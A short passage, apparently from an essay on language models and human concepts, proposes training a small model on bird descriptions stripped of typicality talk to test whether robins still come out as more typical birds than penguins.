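Researchers could do the same for typicality. They would train a small model on text that describes what each bird looks like and does but omits phrases such as "robins and other birds" and any discussion of typicality. The text would mention robins and penguins equally often. If the model still treated robins as better examples of birds, it would have derived this from the birds' properties, much as the prototype account says people do. If it didn't, despite having learned the properties well, the human-like typicality in larger models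 probably comes at least partly from the way people talk about birds.
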